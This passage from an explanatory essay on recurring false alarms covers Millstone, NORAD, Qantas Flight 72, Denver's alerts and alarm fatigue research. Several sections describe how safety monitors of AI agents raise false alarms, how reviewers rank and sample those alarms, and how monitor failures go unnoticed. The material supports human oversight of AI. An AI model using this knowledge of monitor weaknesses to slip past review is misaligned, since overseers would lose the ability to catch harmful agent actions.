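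The plant's own files contained better clues. On 5 December someone reported that the steam valve was moving in steps instead of smoothly. A week later another report described rust-coloured residue on the linkage, and staff closed it, reasoning that corrosion did not affect the pump's current ability to work. The day after the second trip, an equipment operator wrote that the part of the linkage that should roll was dragging instead of turning. Staff closed that report without further action.

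Dominion's procedure required staff to write down their reasons for ruling out each possible failure. In November they concentrated on water and did not adequately justify ruling out the rest. An early assessment ruled out the linkage and valve stem because the turbine had run satisfactorily, yet the same document prescribed more frequent test runs to make sure the stem was not sticking.

The January investigators nearly settled on another wrong cause when they found the reversed joint, which was a real defect. *Millstone Unit 3 Reactor's AFW Near-Miss* (Lochbaum, 2015) lists both the joint and the bearing as contributors to the trips, but the evidence for the joint is weak. It had been backwards since 2008, and a contractor calculated that jamming it would have taken more force than anyone had measured in tests of the linkage.

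The evidence that the bearing was at fault is stronger. The correct type had a bronze insert that let it move without grease, but the wrong type needed lubrication. The supplier had sent ten of the wrong type in 2006 under the correct part number, so checking the number alone would not have revealed the mistake. But the bearing may not explain everything. NRC inspectors found that the valve stem had been travelling about 38% further than the procedure specified, which made it harder for the governor to close the valve. Dominion had overlooked this in its root-cause analysis, though the inspectors could not conclude that it would have changed the finding about the bearing.

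The inspectors also examined the overspeed trigger. Its calibration procedure allowed a limit as low as 4,632 revolutions a minute, and in full-flow tests the turbine had briefly exceeded that speed when staff reduced the load on the pump. A technician could therefore have followed the procedure and still set the trigger low enough to stop a healthy pump. The limit had hardly drifted in practice, so the NRC considered this minor. Checking the trigger after a true alarm is still worthwhile, because the next activation may be false.

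The NRC found that Dominion had failed to identify and correct the fault promptly. Its *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding with Assessment Follow-up* (2014) rated the finding White, the second lowest of four levels, and Dominion did not contest it. The estimated increase in the frequency of core damage was several in a million per year. Most of the increase came from possible fires that would drive operators out of the control room, because the emergency procedures then relied on this pump alone.

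### Testing the cause before restart

The January repair also shows how hard it is to judge a cause under time pressure. Millstone's licence gave Dominion 72 hours to repair the pump or begin shutting the reactor down. Dominion finished the repairs in time but not the tests, and the NRC granted 48 more hours. The NRC's checklist for such extensions includes the question of whether the company fully understands the cause. Dominion declared the pump ready on 27 January, two days before the bearings were compared. The inspectors later accepted that Dominion's information was complete and accurate when it requested the extension, but concluded that the company had not yet found the direct cause.

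A successful test run is weak evidence against an intermittent fault. If the fault stops the pump on a fraction q of starts, the chance of n clean starts while the fault is still there is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that the fault stops one start in five. A pump that still had the fault would pass six weekly tests in a row about 26% of the time, so six passes would not show that it was fixed. It would pass fourteen in a row only about 4% of the time. The NRC counted fourteen starts without an overspeed between January and October 2014, which is fairly good evidence that the correct bearing had helped. The same record would be much weaker evidence for a rarer fault. If the fault stopped one start in fifty, a pump that still had it would start cleanly fourteen times in a row about 75% of the time.

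Engineers can often learn more by trying to reproduce the fault. They could fit the suspect part to a test rig under realistic loads and see whether it sticks. The test conditions matter. Dominion had checked the linkage with a pull test on a stationary valve, which missed the binding. With an AI monitor, a developer can replay the recorded input without the suspected phrase. If the flag disappears, and returns when the phrase is restored, the phrase probably contributed to it.

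Lochbaum wanted the NRC to be stricter about restart after repeated failures. He compared Millstone with the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Vogtle lost all alternating current to its equipment in March 1990, when a truck hit a power-line pole and an emergency generator shut itself down because of a recurring fault. The NRC did not let Vogtle restart until the generator had run successfully more than a dozen times, and then demanded proof that the plant had found and fixed the problem. Requiring both was a good approach because neither a run of successes nor an explanation is convincing alone.

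Proof about one fault does not show that a machine has no others. The Millstone pump failed tests again in July and September 2014, and a plant spokesman told the Associated Press (2014) that the problem was an electrical relay.

### Choosing which AI alarms to open first

An AI monitor can raise more alarms than its reviewers can take through all eight steps, so they have to decide which to open first. The monitor's own score can be a poor guide for that decision.

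*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied four combinations of a monitor and a dataset of recorded agent runs. The monitors raised 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. The false share ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the combinations. In every combination, true and false alarms had overlapping scores, so no cutoff separated them cleanly. The false share would probably be higher in real use, because the datasets are benchmarks.

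The researchers built a program to put the most likely false alarms at the front of the queue. It learns from unlabelled alarms and from 40 runs per combination that people have confirmed as safe and that did not set off the monitor. False alarms are safe runs that did set it off, so a program that learned only what the confirmed safe runs look like would copy the monitor's mistakes.

The program deals with this in three stages. First, it shifts its representation of the safe examples towards the boundary where the monitor starts to raise alarms, and it treats alarms that might be safe more leniently so that it doesn't learn to treat every alarm as dangerous. Next, it trains several rankers from different starting points, takes each alarm's median position across them, and trains a single ranker to reproduce the resulting order. Finally, it adjusts that order based on how well the safe examples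 support each alarm and how the alarms relate to one another.

The test allowed 27 reviews, about 5% of the alarms, and then 104, about 20%. The results for the trained rankers are averages over three training runs, so they include fractions. The results for the random order are calculated from the overall share of false alarms.

| Queue order | False alarms in the first 27 | False alarms in the first 104 |
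|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.7 | 48.7 |
| Monitor's own score | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| A small language model judging each alarm afresh | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, the best earlier method at 27 reviews | 17.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues' program | 22.7 | 65.0 |

The monitors' own scores did no better than chance. The new program found a third more false alarms than PULDA in the first 27 reviews and about a fifth more in the first 104.

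Even so, about four of its first 27 choices were real dangers. In a larger test of 4,054 alarms, the program placed 94 false alarms in the 5% it ranked most likely to be false, compared with 66 for PULDA. That 5% is about 203 alarms, so software that dismissed them unread would have discarded over a hundred real ones. Yan and colleagues therefore leave every alarm in force until a person has reviewed it, and state that a high rank does not prove an alarm is safe. An alarm that nobody has opened should stay undetermined, whatever its rank.

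Reviewing the most likely false alarms first helps a team release agents that the monitor stopped by mistake, or collect examples to diagnose the monitor's errors. It is a bad order for a team whose main job is to stop harm, because that team would review the real dangers last.

### Ranking by severity

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) ranks findings by potential harm. It combines the severity of a failure, the probability that it will happen or recur, and its exposure, meaning how much of the system it affects and for how long. Each finding then gets one of four levels, adapted from a US military safety standard.

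| Level | Kind of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop automatic processing and escalate at once |
| 2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses important findings | A person reviews it before anyone relies on the output |
| 3, marginal | Degrades results that are still usable | People check samples periodically |
| 4, negligible | Has little effect | Software handles it, or staff defer it |

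The "probability" in this scheme is the chance of the failure, which differs from the chance that an alarm is true, and a reviewer needs both. An alarm with a 10% chance of being true may deserve attention before one with a 60% chance if the first concerns customer records and the second concerns the layout of a report. A sensible queue would sort alarms by severity first, then by how likely they are to be true.

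Boston and colleagues tested their method on an early-stage auditing system, using 220 runs on synthetic documents. Fixed rules sent 243 level 2 findings to people and 10,210 level 3 findings to automatic tracking, which cut the number for human review by a factor of 43. This figure measures the work saved, but not whether the rules sorted the findings correctly. The researchers had planted errors in some of the documents, but defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid them, so the monitors' results looked the same for those documents as for clean ones.

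Reviewers should therefore sample the findings they do not plan to read. If someone checks 300 of the 10,210 at random and finds nothing serious, they can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the findings are serious. There could still be about 100 serious cases.

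## Recognising that a false alarm is repeating

When reviewers examine a single activation, they decide whether it was a false alarm and, if the review goes well, identify the cause. To find out whether the same false alarm has happened before, they have to compare the new record with older ones, and the answer depends on which older records they choose.

### Grouping by cause

Most logs are easiest to sort by outcome, with all the reactor trips in one list and all the blocked tool calls in another. This groups unrelated faults together. The Waterford and Hope Creek trips, for example, would be in the same list, but one came from a failed resistor and the other from a testing mistake.

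Sorting events by outcome also separates those with the same cause. A loose connector might trip one channel on Monday without shutting down the reactor. On Thursday, the same fault might shut it down because technicians have put another channel in its tripped state. The two events would appear in different lists, and Monday's might not be listed at all.

Other groupings are more useful:

- **Cause** is the best one, but reviewers often don't know it yet.
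- **Component**, down to the model and serial number, can link events that nobody has explained. If a fault follows a unit when technicians move it to another position, the unit is probably to blame.
- **Software version** shows whether false alarms began with a release.
- **Operating state**, such as start-up, testing or a storm, brings out faults in procedures.

Each record should belong to several groups. Activations with undetermined causes should also stay in the comparison, since reviewers can learn more about a circuit card from three unexplained trips on that card than from any one of them alone.

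### Denver's three mistaken alerts

Denver issued three mistaken public alerts in the first half of 2026. People sent these alerts, but sorting them poses the same problem as sorting false alarms from an automatic trigger.

In January, a person barricaded themselves in a home near the University of Denver. Supervisors drew a map to warn the two blocks around it, but the software sent the warning to the whole county. The director of the city's 911 centre told the TV station Denver7 that staff had followed the procedure and that the vendor's software was wrongly configured. In April, an "all clear" after a robbery went to the whole city, including many people who had not received the warning. In June, staff set off the tornado sirens when no tornado warning was in force. KOAA reported that the city blamed human error and a misunderstanding of the protocol, and found that the sirens had worked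 as designed.

January and June therefore had different causes, but the available reports leave April's undetermined. The 911 director told Denver7 at the time that the vendor had fixed January's fault by rewriting code, and that April's could be technical or human. CBS News later counted April as human error, while Denver7's *Denver announces changes to city-wide alert system after series of blunders* mentions a suspected problem similar to January's. If the software was at fault, the vendor's repair was incomplete and the fault is repeating. If a person was at fault, April still differs from June, because sending a message to too many people is a different mistake from sounding a siren without a warning, and "human error" is too broad a category to suggest a repair.

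No two of the three alerts share a confirmed cause, so a single fix was unlikely to prevent all three. After June, the city required its head of public safety to approve each use of the federal phone-alert system. This would not have stopped January's alert, because the map was correct and the approver would have had no reason to expect the software to ignore it. The city also pointed to another alert service that staff can target more precisely, which does address the problem.

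### How many false alarms are too many

When nobody knows the causes, an unusually high count may still show that something is wrong. Suppose a type of protection unit has averaged 0.5 spurious trips a year, and one unit has just had three. If trips occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly k trips in a year when m are expected follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

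With m = 0.5, the chance of no trips is 60.7%, of one trip 30.3%, and of two trips 7.6%. That leaves about 1.4% for three or more. A manager responsible for this unit alone has good reason to suspect a fault after three trips.

A manager who watches 60 such units has less reason to suspect a fault when one of them trips three times in a year. A healthy unit has a 98.56% chance of staying below three trips, so the chance that all 60 do is 0.9856⁶⁰, or about 42%. In the other 58% of years, at least one healthy unit trips three or more times by chance.

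The count at which someone must investigate is called an action limit. Like a trigger's threshold, it can produce false alarms and misses. The last column below shows how often each limit would catch a unit whose true rate had risen to two trips a year.

| Action limit, trips a year | Chance that one healthy unit reaches it | Chance that at least one of 60 healthy units does | Chance of catching a faulty unit |
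|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | 99.7% | 59% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 58% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.18% | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 1% | 5% |

Raising the limit to five would almost end the needless investigations, but it would miss 19 faulty units in 20. A limit of three is more useful, as long as nobody treats three trips as proof of a fault. If three of the 60 units were faulty, about one faulty unit and 0.8 healthy ones would reach three trips in a typical year, so a flagged unit would be about as likely to be healthy as faulty.

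Two limits make sense. After three trips, an engineer spends an hour comparing the records and investigates further if the trips share a part, a software version or an operating state. After four trips, the plant investigates the unit even if the trips look unrelated.

Repeats also occur by chance when trips are grouped by cause. If the 0.5 trips a year are spread evenly over ten causes, the chance that one particular cause trips one particular unit twice in a year is only 0.12%. But 60 units with ten causes each make 600 combinations, so at least one such pair will occur by chance in about 52% of years. A pair is still worth pursuing, because engineers can remove and examine the part involved, whereas a count of trips doesn't identify a part to examine.

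The expected rate has to come from earlier years or other units, since a rate that includes the suspicious year will partly hide the excess. It should also reflect time in service, so a unit that ran for six months should have an expected count of 0.25. Trips that share an outside cause are not independent, so if one storm trips four units, the engineer should count that as one event.

AI monitors produce much larger counts, so the main worry is whether the flags are independent of each other. If a monitor usually raises 400 false flags a week, chance alone would move that figure by about 20, the square root of 400, so a week with 500 would be far outside normal variation. But if one customer's nightly script had set off 100 of those flags, the monitor would have one problem that repeated 100 times. The developer should group the flags by customer, rule and version before blaming the monitor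 as a whole. This is harder with alerts such as OpenAI's, which omit the monitor's version.

### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) collects data from satellites and radars and warns other command posts of missile attacks. In 1980, officers held a missile display conference to discuss any ambiguous signal. If they saw a possible threat, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people.

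*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, lists four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980. *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, adds an incident on 28 May that did not lead to a conference.

| Date | What produced the warning | Highest response |
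|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit | Threat assessment conference |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data entered the live computers | Threat assessment conference |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet submarine missiles launched in training, one on an unusual path | Threat assessment conference |
| 28 May 1980 | Faulty component | None |
| 3 June 1980 | The same component | Threat assessment conference |
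| 6 June 1980 | The same component | Missile display conference |

Anyone who sorted these events by outcome would have found four threat assessment conferences with four different causes and overlooked a component that caused three false warnings in ten days.

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass attack got into the computers that were processing real warnings. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said the precise failure could not be replicated. NORAD set up a separate $16 million test facility to keep testing away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

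The 1980 warnings came from the equipment that sent NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly transmitted filler messages to check that its lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would appear. A faulty chip in a multiplexer, a device that prepared the messages for transmission, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

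At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles, then soon 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display later showed 2,020 missiles. NORAD's screens showed none, because they got their data by another route, and no satellite or radar had detected a launch. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, but SAC's alert lasted about half an hour, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

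The 28 May display had lasted only six seconds, but it too had shown 2,020 missiles at SAC. The matching number was much better evidence of a repeating fault than the number of false alarms. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computer or communications errors happened two or three times a year, but Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of them before June 1980. At three errors a year, two would occur within six days of each other by chance in about one year in seven.

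After 3 June, engineers installed a program to catch the error if it returned, and ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce it, which they did on 6 June. The new program did not detect the error immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Unlike the November 1979 false alarm, this one came from a hardware fault, but both times NORAD was running a test on equipment connected to the real command posts. A list of false alarms sorted only by cause would hide that link. The separate test facility did not begin operating until late September 1980.

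NORAD switched to a backup computer after 6 June and then made more lasting changes:

- It replaced the filler messages with ones that contained no missile counts.
- It added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it.
- It gave its own command post a display of what it was sending to the others.

SAC also told its duty officer to check NORAD's warnings against data straight from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting crews. These measures were wise because they would catch corrupted messages whatever the cause. Engineers from Ford Aerospace and NORAD identified the chip as the source of the problem, but four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason it failed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says only that the chip "supposedly" caused the incidents.

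GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, reports that false warnings continued after the repairs. The repairs may still have worked, because the system could produce false warnings in other ways. Only separate counts for each cause could show whether they did (a later section covers comparisons before and after a fix).

### Qantas Flight 72

A fault that returns after two years is much harder to recognise than one that occurs three times in ten days, as NORAD's did. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was flying from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false readings. These units measure speed, altitude, movement and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers could filter out most false readings, but not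 spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart, and they responded to these by pitching the nose down. This spurious activation injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The same unit, serial number 4167, had sent similar false data on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006. A different unit did so on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. Neither event caused an in-flight upset.

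Evidence in ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report, suggests why the 2006 event attracted so little attention. The aircraft had flown normally, and investigators had no data from the unit's built-in test equipment for that flight. Those data might not have helped much anyway, because the test equipment was not effective at detecting this fault or reporting it properly, according to the findings reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. When crews on Qantas's A330s reported a fault in one of these units, maintenance staff usually found nothing wrong, and the units then worked without further trouble. The 2006 event probably looked like another such case.

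An action limit could not have helped either, because the unit's second known event was the accident. A full investigation of the first event, with the unit's data preserved, was the best chance of finding the fault earlier.

Once investigators had linked the events, the serial number was strong evidence that this unit was unusually prone to the fault. The fault had appeared three times in over 128 million hours of operation across all units of this model. Unit 4167 dated from 2002, so it could have run for at most about 54,000 hours by the time of the accident. If all units were equally prone to the fault, a unit of that age would have had at most about a one in 800 chance of showing it even once, but this one had shown it twice. *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA Flight QF72*, which reprints the ATSB's findings, does not include this calculation but also concludes that the unit probably had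 a marginal hardware weakness.

Investigators also had to rule out events that looked similar but involved different problems. In February 2008, another Qantas A330 displayed some of the same fault messages, but test data from its unit confirmed an ordinary failure. The Air France aircraft that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 was also an A330, but the ATSB noted that its units came from a different manufacturer and that its fault messages followed a different pattern.

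The cause of the false data remains unknown. Engineers took unit 4167 apart, tested its nine modules separately, and subjected it to rapid changes in temperature and vibration. They exposed a similar unit to radio interference at about 2.5 times its design level. None of these tests reproduced the fault. All three events happened off Western Australia, and Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* describes long-running speculation about a naval radio station there. Investigators flew the accident aircraft near the transmitting station for about two hours and measured nothing unusual.

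The ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, for example by sending an altitude as an angle of attack. It thought a rare event had triggered this in slightly susceptible hardware. Airbus redesigned how the flight computers handle angle of attack, and the manufacturer improved the unit's detection of bad data; neither change required knowing what the event was.

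### The duty to prevent a repeat

Federal quality assurance rules require US nuclear plants to promptly identify and correct failures, malfunctions and defective parts in their safety equipment (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B, Criterion XVI). If a fault is significant, the plant must also find its cause, act to prevent a recurrence, document what it did, and report it to the appropriate managers.

Appendix B does not define "significant", and a plant that treats a failed relay as minor can replace it without learning why it failed. That is reasonable for a single failure, but a second failure from the same cause shows that replacement was not enough. The plant should then treat the fault as significant, even if each failure did little harm. At Millstone, for example, fitting new bearings of the same wrong type could not prevent the next failure.

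### Learning from other plants

A plant may have only one or two units of a given type, so a fault may recur at another plant before it recurs at the first. The NRC can send a generic letter to warn every plant that might be affected. It used Generic Letter 83-28 to share the lessons of Salem. The NRC's earlier *Multiple Equipment Failures in Safety-Related Systems* (1979) followed a false alarm.

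An operator at a pressurised water reactor was testing one of the safeguards system's two trains. The test called for a high steam flow signal, but the operator mistakenly added a low steam pressure signal. Together the signals indicated a broken steam line, so the system tripped the reactor and began closing the main steam valves. One valve stuck open. This created a real pressure difference between two steam lines, and the other train started safety injection. Then a feedwater valve failed to close, a feedwater pump tripped on overspeed, and a relief valve did not fully reseat.

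The NRC told all operators of pressurised water reactors to check whether similar errors had happened or could happen at their plants, and to reply within 30 days. It was worried about an "apparent sense of complacency" towards routine tests, which had too often caused needless trips and injections. At the plant where the event occurred, faulty solenoids had jammed both the steam valve and the feedwater valve, and the NRC also wanted to know whether the two failures had a common cause.

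Regulators in different countries share experience through a reporting system that the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set up in 1978 and has run jointly with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1983. According to the NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), 35 countries take part. The agencies call an event recurring if its safety significance and its causes are both the same as or similar to those of an earlier event. This definition is better than one based on outcome, but it can be applied only after someone has found the cause.

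The reporting system is better for finding possible causes than for counting events. National regulators choose which events to submit, and the IAEA's *Highlights from the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS)* (2012) warns readers not to use the reports for statistics. It also puts each event in a single category, even though many fit several, so plant staff looking for a repeated false alarm should read the full reports.

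One earlier event in the summary closely resembles Millstone's. A turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pump had tripped repeatedly on overspeed, and the operator blamed condensed water in the turbine. The operator did not clearly identify the root causes, and the pump later failed to start because a steam valve did not open. The reviewers concluded that dealing only with the apparent cause may not stop a recurring fault. An engineer at Millstone who found this event by searching for "overspeed" and "feedwater pump" could instead have felt surer that water was to blame. Engineers can use reports from other plants to identify possible causes, but they still have to test those causes against evidence from their own plant.

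Even an accurate report does not guarantee that a plant will fix the problem. Among the 246 reports that countries submitted for 2015 to 2017, the NEA and IAEA found events similar to those of earlier years. They inferred that plants had not always carried out corrective actions effectively.

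## Why known false alarms go uncorrected

People may know about a repeating false alarm for years before anyone corrects it. Those who receive the alarm adapt, perhaps by answering it more slowly or cancelling it sooner. Their employer also lives with the fault, because that usually looks cheaper than repairing it.

### Safety injections and Generic Issue 8

During the 1970s, many pressurised water reactors in the United States started safety injection when nothing required it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, noticed the problem in event reports from 1976 to 1978. A fuller review then covered 1969 to October 1980, and the NRC took up the problem as Generic Issue 8.

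Plants designed by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox had especially high rates. At the Babcock & Wilcox plants, operators used to start injection pumps by hand after a reactor trip to restore the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls coolant pressure. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they received instructions to stop. Later work showed that the practice was unnecessary, and the rate fell. Many Westinghouse plants still had a high rate, possibly because their design included more signals that could start an injection.

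Operators generally stopped a needless injection within one to eight minutes, after checking other instruments, to limit the boron it added. The NRC feared that this habit might lead them to stop a needed injection too, and to reset the signal without carefully checking the state of the plant.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every plant to include in its emergency procedures the conditions for stopping an injection. Even so, operators at Surry in August 1980 and at H. B. Robinson in January 1981 stopped injections in less than two minutes, which the NRC thought was too short for a thorough check. At Robinson, the conditions were in the loss-of-coolant procedure, which an operator would open only after deciding that the injection was not spurious. Operators had no written criteria for making that decision.

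This gap in the procedure is better evidence of a problem than the two quick stops. An operator who recognises an obvious false alarm in 90 seconds may just be good at the job. The NRC did not claim that either plant had needed the injection, and it admitted that the effect of repeated false alarms on operators was hard to quantify.

NRC staff saw a possible need for a diagnostic tool with definite criteria. They also wanted a procedure for recovering from a needless injection, so that the operator's next steps would not prevent the system from restarting if a real leak followed. The NRC then closed Issue 8 as a separate issue because its wider programme to improve emergency procedures already covered the concern. That was reasonable as long as the new procedures helped operators recognise when injection was needed. They had a fair chance of doing so, since a main aim of the programme was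 to describe the symptoms of an emergency more clearly.

### Experiments on unreliable alarms

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students who worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all the alarms or none.

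Probability matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Let q be the share of alarms that are true, c the cost of answering one, and L the loss from leaving a true one unanswered. Answering an alarm is worthwhile if

qL > c

If this holds for one alarm, it holds for all of them, so the person should answer every alarm. Otherwise they should answer none. Someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms because a quarter are true leaves three-quarters of the real dangers unanswered.

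The AI monitor in the earlier worked example raised 1,095 flags, of which 95 were true. A reviewer who matched probabilities would open about 95 of the flags and find about eight of the dangerous sessions. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms this unreliable, so real reviewers might behave differently, but the example shows that a reviewer can miss most of the dangerous sessions a good monitor flags.

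Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To recognise a failure, a student had to work out the gauge's value and compare it with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. Each student did 20 practice trials and then 80 more, and the gauge showed a failure in half of those 80.

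One group of students had no alarm, the second had a perfect alarm, the third had an alarm that gave many false alarms, and the fourth had an alarm that missed many failures. Students with an imperfect alarm knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The last column of the table shows d′, which measures how well people distinguish failures from normal readings (higher is better).

| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Seconds to respond to a failure when the alarm sounded | d′ |
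|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | – | 0.91 (no alarm to hear) | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 | 2.61 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse than students with no alarm, even though they rarely ignored the system. They accepted 93% of its true alarms, compared with 96% for the perfect alarm, but took about four times as long to do so. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge before they answered. The checks were not very effective, because the students also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

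The false alarms affected behaviour even when the alarm was silent. This alarm never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But they followed the moving target less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, found similar evidence by tracking eye movements in a simulated drone experiment. False alarms are easy to notice and annoying, so they may reduce people's trust in everything the system does.

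Some people respond to false alarms by checking less. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a traffic display with more false alerts. The pilots complied with it less and did better at a task that resembled flying, apparently because they paid less attention to the alerts and had more time for the task. This may work well while all the alerts are false, but it is dangerous when another aircraft is really approaching.

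### Why air traffic controllers did not ignore true alerts

In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect among working controllers. An air traffic control computer raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. The researchers examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities to see whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, and how long that took.

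Forty-seven percent of the alerts were classed as false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it late, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

The students and the controllers faced similar shares of false alarms, 44% (32 of 72) in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues and 47% for the controllers, so this share can't explain why they behaved so differently. The more likely explanation is that controllers had a good source of information besides the alarm. They watch the traffic continuously and can see at a glance whether two aircraft are converging, whereas the students had to do arithmetic while steering with a joystick. Controllers also have long training and know what a collision would mean.

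People may also have more reason to doubt a system when they can't see why a false alarm sounded, although neither study tested this directly. The controller can probably often see why a false conflict alert sounded, because the two aircraft really are near each other.

The field study covered only five facilities, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. A controller who turns an aircraft before the alert can't be late in answering it, so good anticipation could hide a weaker response to the alert itself.

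A result at 47% does not apply to every control room, either. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route facilities were nuisance alerts. Its method relied partly on whether controllers had responded, so it may have counted some real alerts that controllers ignored as nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African system to be false. Controllers there saw about one alert a day and one real conflict every five or six months, which gave them little practice in treating an alert as true.

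The evidence suggests that false alarms do the most harm when people depend on the alarm and can't check it quickly. A reactor operator facing a safety injection in 1981 was somewhere between the students and the controllers, with many instruments to consult but no written criteria for interpreting them. Safety injection starts automatically, so an operator who had stopped trusting it would switch it off too soon rather than respond too late. A person reviewing an AI monitor's flags may be closer to the students, especially if each check means reading a long transcript.

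Skilled staff can also make it less likely that anyone will correct a false alarm. If controllers handle hundreds of false alarms well, their managers will see few delays and no accidents, and may conclude that the alert system needs no work.

### Resetting costs less than repair

A reset may take one person a few seconds, while a repair can require an engineer, spare parts and permission to take equipment out of service. An operator could stop a needless safety injection in a few minutes, but reducing the number of injections took far more work. At Beaver Valley, a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, the owner designed a simpler set of starting signals and applied to the NRC for a licence amendment.

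Repair can still be cheaper in the long run. If a fault will cause n more false alarms, each costing c to reset, then a repair that costs R saves money when

nc > R

The operator at the control panel handles a false alarm once and has little reason to think about how often it will recur. Only someone who sees the total burden across all shifts can properly compare it with the effort of a repair. Even they will underestimate the benefit of the repair if they leave out the chance that a tired or distrustful colleague will miss a real alarm.

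Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and certifies that they meet technical standards, describes in *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) how its staff and the crew of a large cruise ship worked through the ship's ten most frequent alarms. This cut the number of alarms by 21% in the first week, equivalent to 101,925 alarms over six months. If an officer spent five seconds on each alarm (an assumed figure), the crew would have saved about 140 hours, although no single officer would have noticed a saving of five seconds.

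Many of the faults were ordinary, such as badly adjusted processes, faulty instruments and poor initial setup of the equipment. Crews could often deal with them without the manufacturer, but they needed time, resources and determined senior managers. This suggests that the alarms had persisted because of priorities rather than technical difficulty.

Known false alarms can go uncorrected because people treat the reset as the repair. This is probably happening if a trigger has 200 resets in the alarm log and no work order in the maintenance records. Another sign is that everyone on a shift knows the quickest way to clear the alarm but nobody can say why it sounds.

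Some crews do more than reset alarms. New Atlas' *The ship that cried wolf* reports that crews have rewired systems so that alarms never sound. Such a bypass may go unrecorded, and the next crew may take the silence to mean that all is well.

### Volume hides the fault

The cruise ship was one of 11 ships studied for Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), which analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events from data covering more than 2,000 days. In interviews at an earlier stage of the work, 65 seafarers had complained of too many alarms, and the new data let researchers compare these impressions with the ships' logs.

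The seafarers had understated how many alarms they received. On one large cruise ship, engineers estimated 22 an hour, but the log showed an average of 105. The Maritime Executive's *LR incessant shipboard alarms can be solved with clear safety benefits* (2026) gives the highest average as about 2,600 a day. New Atlas reports a peak during disturbances of 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly eight a second, too many for anyone to read, let alone investigate.

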